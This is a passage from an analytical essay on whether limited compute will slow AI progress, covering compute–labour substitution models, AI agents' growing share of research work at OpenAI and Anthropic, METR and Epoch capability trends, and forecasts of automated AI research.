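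Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose a model's capabilities (C) equal ten times the smaller of two numbers, the quality of its algorithms (A) and its training compute (T). If A is 5 and T is 10, C is 50. Doubling A raises C to 100. Further improvements in algorithms then have no effect until the developer gets more compute, because T now limits C.

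The real relationship is surely less rigid. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past improvements favoured large runs partly because developers were planning large runs and looked for methods to suit them. If chips stayed scarce, developers might look for ways to get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Past data can't show how well this would work, because no leading developer has had to try it.

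Data could also set a limit if it accounts for much of the measured progress. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pre-training text gives a one-time boost, but that developers can keep adding problems for reasoning training and might automate some of that work.

### Replacing compute with research labour

A developer short of chips could hire more researchers, who might design experiments more carefully and run fewer useless ones. Whitfill and Wu describe this trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

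F = [γ × Kᵖ + (1 − γ) × Lᵖ]^(1 ÷ p), where p = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

- F is research input, the effective amount of research effort.
- K is the compute available for research.
- L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- γ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour and compute replace each other.
- p is shorthand for an exponent that depends only on σ.

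When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

Suppose both weights are 0.5 and K and L both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, p is −1 and the formula simplifies to F = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ K + 0.5 ÷ L). Increasing labour tenfold while K stays at 1 then raises the research input from 1 to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. The following table shows how this result varies with the elasticity when compute stays fixed.

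| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, fixed compute limits research input, however much labour is added. The limit depends on the weight given to compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour would double research input if that weight were 0.5 and multiply it by five if the weight were 0.2.

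### Why the estimates of the elasticity contradict each other

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices. If a company keeps its costs as low as possible, the ratio of compute to labour follows their relative price:

change in ln(K ÷ L) = σ × change in ln(w ÷ r)

Here w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave the estimate of 2.58, which means a company uses six times as much compute per employee when its relative price halves.

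The second version of the model, which gave an estimate of about zero, counts experiments near the scale of the leading models instead of raw compute. Suppose the price of a FLOP halves while leading training runs grow tenfold. An experiment at a fixed fraction of full scale then costs five times as much. A company that still runs as many of these experiments per employee pays the higher price because it can't do without them. The same rise in spending on compute therefore looks like a response to falling prices in the first version, but in the second it looks like companies needing experiments that have become more expensive.

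Random error probably doesn't explain the contradiction. With Whitfill and Wu's allowance for errors in the data, the ranges within two standard errors are about 1.3 to 3.9 for the first estimate and −0.9 to 0.7 for the second. Neither range includes 1, the value that separates the two conclusions.

Both versions assume a constant ratio of research to training compute, but an error in that ratio could distort the second estimate more. Whitfill and Wu consider the data better for the raw-compute version, but they point out that if raw compute were the right measure, taking the size of training runs into account shouldn't have changed the estimate, and it changed a great deal. The staff numbers also include people in sales and operations, and for many of the years the wages are guesses based on job advertisements and similar sources.

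Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct experiment, in which a developer gives its teams random amounts of staff and compute and compares their progress. That would be expensive, and a cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### What AI agents now do in research

AI agents could add a great deal of research labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

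The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute had grown significantly over the same period, so agents don't account for the whole increase. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

According to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, which was out by late November, agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. These are again OpenAI's own estimates, and the mix of tasks may have changed because researchers choose what to hand over.

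Agents' success varies widely by task. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. The rate was 25% for writing the software that runs and serves models and 29% for building environments to train or test them, according to the Russian press report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents are therefore still unreliable at building environments, and good ones are already hard for developers to get. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

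This unevenness matters because research tasks depend on one another. If people must still do a third of the work and agents do the rest instantly, research becomes at most three times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar model of progress, in which better technology makes AI labour cheaper and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The model covers only labour and leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

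OpenAI's staff say people still supply most of the main ideas. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although models helped carry them out. Some pre-training researchers said they had developed solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

Anthropic's evidence is more striking, but it is also self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues cite its engineers' estimate that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, though they think this figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, in which the model did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

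### How much OpenAI's researchers value their agents

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

As a rough calculation from these answers, if losing 30% of compute hurts as much as losing 40% of staff, compute has a weight of about 0.59 in the production function at an elasticity of 1. Either loss then reduces research input by 19%, so having the agents raises it by about 23%. At an elasticity of 0.5, compute has a weight of 0.61 and the agents raise research input by 26%. These gains are valuable but far smaller than the productivity figures suggest.

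The calculation treats the median answers to two questions as one person's view, and the staff may have been thinking of short-term disruption. It also can't distinguish between the two elasticities, because both fit the answers equally well. OpenAI could distinguish them by asking about cuts of several sizes.

One experiment suggests that agents also run out of easy improvements quickly. METR had agents compete with people at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed, based on interviews with contributors. The agents' first improvements cost less, but they stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars per run, including chips for their experiments. This pattern comes from a single agent run on one small model, so it may not hold for newer agents or larger projects.

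### Agents need chips too

An AI agent doing research uses compute that could have run experiments, so automating research can ease a shortage of researchers while worsening a shortage of chips.

The median OpenAI researcher used about $600 of agent work a day in mid-August at API prices, the prices outside customers pay. This rose to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. Using data that must have come from OpenAI, Epoch AI found in early October that the researchers' spending had recently been doubling roughly every month. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which spending barely moved in early summer and then jumped from late July. He guesses that this was when employees got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

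The average is higher than the median because a few researchers use very large amounts. In October, each researcher in the top tenth used at least $23,000 a day. If everyone else in the upper half used at least the median, the average across all researchers was at least $3,260 a day.

Suppose OpenAI has 2,000 research staff who each use $5,000 of agent work per day, 250 days a year. At API prices, this would total $2.5 billion a year. If those prices are about seven times the cost of supplying the compute, the same ratio as for Anthropic's revenue, the real cost is about $360 million. That is 2% of the $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on research and development compute in 2026. Four monthly doublings would raise the share to 30%, and spending on agents would use up the whole amount in less than six months if it kept doubling at that rate.

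OpenAI hasn't disclosed the actual share. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported hundredfold growth over six months, which means only that the share was at most 1% at the start. Supervision also requires compute. The Rundown AI relays an OpenAI estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers.

The production function shows how agents can use too much of a team's research compute. Suppose that each tenth of the compute given to agents adds twice as much labour as the team's human members supply. The rest goes to experiments, and both weights in the function are 0.5.

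| Research compute used by agents | Total labour | Research input, elasticity 0.5 | Research input, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 3 | 1.38 | 1.64 |
| 30% | 7 | 1.27 | 2.21 |
| 50% | 11 | 0.96 | 2.35 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a team that gave half its compute to agents would achieve less than it did without them, but at an elasticity of 1 it would more than double its research input. The number of agents a developer should run therefore also depends on the elasticity, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine.

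OpenAI's experience in August suggests that experiments compete for chips. On 7 August the company restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and in the following week the chips assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59%. Researchers moved other models onto about 85% of the freed capacity, so they evidently had other work waiting. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

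Agents can also save compute. If they notice a failing training run sooner, the team can stop it and use the chips for something else. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol independently made several improvements that let the company run its models more efficiently. If a developer uses half its compute to serve customers and half for development, cutting the compute needed for customers by a fifth frees a tenth of its chips, enough to give development 20% more. These savings are limited, though. Cunningham and colleagues note that a program already running at 50% of the possible efficiency can at most double its speed.

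### Could AI progress sustain itself without more compute?

Better models could speed up research enough to produce still better models, even if the number of chips stayed the same. Whitfill and Wu describe the pace of algorithmic progress as

yearly improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant, and F is the research input introduced earlier. φ measures whether past progress makes new improvements easier or harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the effort lost when many researchers work in parallel. Once AI systems can fully replace human researchers, better algorithms also increase F, because the same chips can run more of these systems.

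If the elasticity is above 1, progress keeps accelerating whenever φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on F, and progress can accelerate only if φ alone is greater than 1. Each improvement would have to make the next one so much easier to find that a constant number of human researchers would make faster and faster progress. The long decline in research productivity in other fields makes this implausible.

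Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a slightly better model would have to increase research effort for the acceleration to sustain itself, which lets them avoid choosing an elasticity. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Across past models, one more point on the index took about 15% more training compute. They assume that 15% more algorithmic efficiency would also add one point, and that achieving it takes about 15% more research effort. A model that is one point better must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% to produce the next point.

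Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with Anthropic's figures. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If engineers are now four times as productive, their productivity has risen by about 9% per point (4^(1 ÷ 16) = 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, even on a generous estimate of productivity.

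Weaker feedback can still speed up progress. If the gain is 9% per point rather than the 15% needed, a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another 0.56% through better models, then another 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. But the first 1% has to come from something else, such as more staff or chips. If the supply of chips grows more slowly, the amplified part of the progress slows too.

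The threshold depends strongly on how fast algorithms improve. If research effort triples each year and efficiency grows tenfold, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and Anthropic's 9% would exceed it. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold, the threshold is about 42%. The gain per point has probably increased. If AI gave engineers no help over the first 8 of those 16 points, the fourfold improvement would amount to 19% for each of the last 8. But engineers' labour is only part of what research needs, and a twofold improvement would amount to just over 4% per point across all 16.

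Cunningham and colleagues also give a way to estimate the feedback from spending:

gain in research effort per point = q × share of research spending that goes to running agents

Here q measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Estimates from 2023 imply that a one-point improvement is worth as much as running 15–30% more copies, though Cunningham and colleagues consider these figures out of date. For the gain to reach 15%, agents would have to take about half of all research spending, including salaries, at the upper estimate, and all of it at the lower one. A developer that spent a tenth of its research budget on agents would gain only 1.5–3% per point, and gaining more this way would mean taking money and chips away from its experiments.

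## Do measured trends show a slowdown, and what do models of slower compute growth predict?

If reasoning training reached the limits of total compute in 2026, and neither researchers nor AI agents made up for it, the best models should have improved more slowly since then. The two most widely used public measures show no slowdown up to autumn 2026. But they are too imprecise to rule out a recent one, and compute can limit a developer's progress even when it is steady.

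### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI notes that this acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimates growth of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

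OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025, shortly before Josh You forecast that growth in reasoning training would slow. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a score of 166. The best score rose 19 points in about 17 months, or just under 14 a year, so progress since the forecast has matched the trend.

A slowdown that began in spring 2026, around the time You's forecast implied, would be hard to see in these numbers. If the best score had risen by 14 points a year until April 2026 and then by 8 points a year, it would have reached 164 in September instead of 166. That 2-point difference is smaller than the 90% confidence interval for o3, which is about 3 points wide. Claude Fable 5.1, the second-best model, scored exactly 164, so the evidence against a recent slowdown depends on a single model. A slowdown in spring 2025 is much easier to rule out, because it would have left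 the best score at about 158.

The faster pace may also be limited to certain subjects. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three measures that focus mainly on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers. It found none in WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models solve without external tools, though the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

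### METR's time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a given success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long skilled people take to complete each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

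According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, the 50% time horizon has doubled every seven months since 2019 and every four months since 2024. The exact pace depends on which tasks are used to measure it. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

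The best models have since become too capable for these tasks to measure reliably. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

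METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), released on 20 November 2026, is an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to MIT Technology Review's account, relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

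Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model can therefore increase its time horizon tenfold from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

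This could explain an apparent slowdown in the 80% horizon. A reader commenting on the essay *METR Time Horizons* observes that it rose quickly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, then returned to its earlier slope after o3, and suggests that compute had begun to limit reasoning training. But the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it passed through the easy range later. It may instead have slowed because it reached the range where longer tasks are harder.

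### Progress on real research tasks

In OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, the growth in time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. Curves of METR's type, fitted to the success rates that OpenAI reported for two-to-eight-hour tasks in March and October 2026, give a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's recent trend. The 80% horizon from the same curves barely grew, from 13 minutes to 16 minutes.

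The 80% figures are rough because they extend the curves far below the shortest tasks used to fit them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar conclusion from more detailed data. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and finds that OpenAI's grew far more slowly than METR's trend predicts. Horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times longer than OpenAI's. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that an expert may need only a tenth as long.

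### Anthropic's acceleration

Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data included three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026.

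Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis methods, and is 1.4 when METR includes all developers' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. That would exaggerate the later acceleration. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

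METR thinks AI's contribution to research accounts for most of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't. This doesn't show how much progress depends on compute, because training compute may have kept growing at its old rate and contributed as much each year as before, while something else sped up progress. METR's judgment also doesn't cover compute for experiments, which may have grown faster, given the nearly fivefold rise in Anthropic's development spending.

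In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw no significant limit on progress over the next 12 months from training compute, experimental compute, algorithms or data. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because, according to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

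### Why steady progress is weak evidence against a compute limit

Progress can be steady because the leading developers' compute has kept growing quickly. If compute determines the pace of progress, no slowdown should be expected until this growth slows.

Even if reasoning training has reached its limit within the total, developers may be getting their gains elsewhere. The possible sources of progress would leave different patterns:

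| Main source of recent gains | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| More reasoning training | Gains mostly in subjects with automatic graders |
| Larger base models | Gains in nearly all subjects, even without written reasoning, but a higher cost per token |
| Better methods | Small models improve too, and a given performance takes less training compute |
| More training problems | Sudden gains in the subjects that the new problems cover |
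| Longer answers | Gains that shrink when answers have a fixed length |

The weak results on judgment tasks are consistent with more reasoning training, but also with a shortage of training problems outside mathematics and programming. Other evidence indicates that base models matter. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview may owe its high scores to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain. Anthropic's figures put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, and Claude Opus 4.7, a later and reportedly smaller model, only 1 point above it. If better methods had caused the jump, Opus 4.7 should have gained more from them.

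Longer answers can't explain all of the improvement either. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests Astra without written reasoning and puts its 50% time horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is uncertain because Astra solves nearly all of the tasks, but an improvement this large must come from the model itself.

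Outsiders can't separate these causes by comparing successive models, because developers usually change several things at once. A developer could separate them by training several versions of the same model and changing one thing at a time, but this would be very expensive at full scale.

Slower compute growth would also take effect gradually. A developer whose compute grows 2.5-fold each year instead of fourfold has 38% less than expected after one year and 61% less after two. The shortage would affect its new models only after it had finished the experiments and training needed to produce them.

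The size of the resulting slowdown depends on how much software progress relies on compute growth. Epoch AI estimates that better software reduces the training compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in compute, this is equivalent to compute growing 24-fold a year. If compute growth fell to 2.5-fold and software kept improving at the same rate, the combined growth would be 15-fold, and the index would rise by about 12 points a year instead of 14. If software progress slowed in the same proportion as compute growth, the index would rise by only about 9 points a year.

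### A model that links time horizons to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress does depend on compute. Their model starts from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

- Y is the 50% time horizon.
- C is training compute.
- A measures the quality of algorithms, which makes each unit of training compute more effective.
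- F converts this effective compute into a time horizon.
- E is the compute used for experiments.
- β, which is positive, measures how much harder improvements get as algorithms advance.
- λ measures how much additional experiments help.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic quality, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If experiments grow at a steady rate, algorithms improve until their own growth keeps this ratio constant. From then on,

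growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so twofold annual growth is half as fast as fourfold growth. If a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by ε%, then

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments take constant shares of development compute, so C and E both grow at the same rate, g. The result is

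growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that ε was constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

They estimate ε at 0.454, and they use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. Fourfold annual growth in compute then gives a doubling time of 6.8 months, close to the seven months that METR measured up to 2025. The model's predictions for slower growth are:

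| Annual growth in compute | Annual growth in time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.4× | 7 months |
| 2.5× | 2.3× | 10 months |
| 2× | 1.8× | 14 months |
| 1.5× | 1.4× | 23 months |

The same equations can be used to estimate the effect of rising research overhead. Suppose development compute grows fourfold a year but overhead doubles each year, so compute for the final runs only doubles. If experiments already take most of the compute, their compute still grows about fourfold a year and they keep improving algorithms. Time horizons would then grow about 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.4-fold, which is roughly a quarter slower in logarithmic terms. If total compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold, the logarithmic growth rate would drop by twice as much, because compute for both training and experiments would grow more slowly.

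### Where the seven-year delay comes from

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They converted the spending into compute by assuming that chips keep getting cheaper at the historical rate. In this forecast, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

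On this path, AI systems reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They reach 80% seven years later than the trend implies. The second delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth takes place after the slowdown. If the growth rate halves, a milestone due on trend one year after the slowdown arrives one year late, and one due seven years after the slowdown arrives seven years late.

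The seven-year figure therefore depends heavily on the starting point, and models have improved faster since the paper appeared. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from then on, it would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in spring 2028, so a slowdown from 2028 would hardly delay it.

Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours in early 2026. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach one month in mid-2029. If that growth rate halved at the start of 2028, the horizon would reach one month in late 2030, a delay of about a year and a half instead of seven years. These dates rely on uncertain measurements near the limit of METR's tasks, but they show how quickly new results can shrink the predicted delay.

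### How well the assumptions hold up

Compute and time horizons grew together, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. OpenAI's staff also grew steadily over the same period, by about 1.6-fold a year. Any input that grew at a constant rate would fit the time horizons just as well, and we could distinguish these explanations only with data from a period in which compute growth changed.

Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that doesn't depend on time. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, because each family's models share algorithms but differ in training compute. They measured the Llama models' horizons directly and estimated the rest from benchmarks. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within the groups, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model's developer had divided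 compute between model size and data.

This is reasonable evidence that compute and time horizons are linked, but almost all of that compute was used for pre-training. None of the models were reasoning models, so the slope may differ for reasoning training.

The slope also seemed to flatten for the largest models, which would make a slowdown worse. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the projected delay for one-week tasks at 50% success grew from two years to seven.

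Progress since 2024 is hard to reconcile with the model. Time horizons doubled every four months, which is eightfold growth a year. Under the estimates above, this would require compute to grow more than tenfold a year, but OpenAI's grew only about fourfold. *METR Time Horizons* argues that reasoning training produced the additional progress with almost no extra compute, which suggests that capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed. If reasoning training was a one-time gain, the model could still hold over longer periods, and the doubling time should return to about seven months once that gain is used up.

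The most disputed assumption in Whitfill and colleagues' model is that only compute improves algorithms. This assumption rules out self-sustaining software progress, and they say the model stops applying if such progress begins.

The paper's appendix adds research labour to the model, using the production function with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If staff grows 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Under the paper's estimates, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to make up for a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold. No company can hire that fast, but AI agents might supply that much labour. If the elasticity is below 1, even this may not be enough.

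### What happens when a project loses nine tenths of its compute

A sudden cut in compute affects progress differently from slower growth. Researchers used a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI research might become automated, to compare two projects at the same level of capability. Neither project gets any more chips or staff, and one also loses 90% of its compute for experiments, AI agents and final training. In the median simulation, the project that loses compute takes about six times as long as the other to reach the next milestone, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

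The simulation treats development as one continuous training run:

rate of progress = T × S ÷ P

Here T is the training compute used per year, S is the efficiency of the current software, and P is all the effective training accumulated so far. When T falls to a tenth of its previous level, progress is ten times slower at first. But the project keeps its existing models and its software continues to improve, so S grows faster than P and progress partly recovers.

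The recovery is incomplete because the project also does less research. If its research effort falls by a factor of m, the lasting slowdown is

N = (m × 10ᵇ)^(1 ÷ (1 + b))

where b measures how quickly further software improvements get harder to find. With m = 4 and b = 1, the slowdown is √40, or about 6.3 times. If improvements never got harder, it would be 4 times, and if they got harder extremely quickly, it would approach 10 times.

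Forecasts of progress under slower compute growth depend heavily on how they treat past training. Multiplying all compute ever used by the latest software efficiency would imply that a new algorithm improves training runs that finished years ago. A project with very little compute would then seem to progress almost as fast as before, even though it has to train a model with the new algorithm to benefit from it.

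Both simulated projects behind the sixfold figure have a fixed number of chips, whereas real developers expect to keep adding them, so the figure doesn't predict the effect of slower compute growth. If a developer lost 90% of its compute once and then resumed fourfold annual growth, it would regain its former level in 20 months. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, its progress would eventually return to the original rate but remain about 20 months behind its old path.

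Slower growth reduces compute much less at first than a sudden cut does, but the shortfall keeps increasing. After almost five years, a developer whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year has a tenth of the compute it would have had with fourfold growth. Benchmarks would probably reveal a sudden cut within months, but they might not clearly show slower growth for a year or more.

### Forecasts of slower and faster progress

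*METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, predicts that time horizons will return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, when reasoning training accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. It cites a different argument, from Toby Ord, that leads to a similar forecast. If recent gains came mainly from longer answers, progress should slow as the cost of inference limits how much longer answers can get. Even so, the essay gives a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Two years of unusually fast growth would already have made time horizons about ten times as long as the older trend implied.

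*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* considers the faster trend more likely to continue. On that trend, AI would be able to do one-month software tasks by the end of 2027, rather than the end of 2029 on the older trend. The essay expects AI to automate AI research by the end of 2028, before a possible slowdown in compute around 2030. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, which predicts automation even earlier. In that extrapolation, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and automation is plausibly almost complete by the end of that year.

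These forecasts mostly agree that compute can't keep growing at its present rate, but they differ on whether algorithms can keep improving quickly when compute for experiments grows more slowly. If they can, AI agents could keep research accelerating even after growth in the chip supply slows. Otherwise, automated researchers will compete for the same chips, and progress will slow along with compute growth.

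Timing also matters, because if agents take over most research by 2028, much of the acceleration could happen before compute growth slows. Naam's figures cast doubt on such an early date, since research requires reliable work on tasks much longer than 16 minutes. But research at Anthropic seems, from METR's findings, to have sped up while people still direct it and agents mostly assist them, which is a reason to take the early date seriously.
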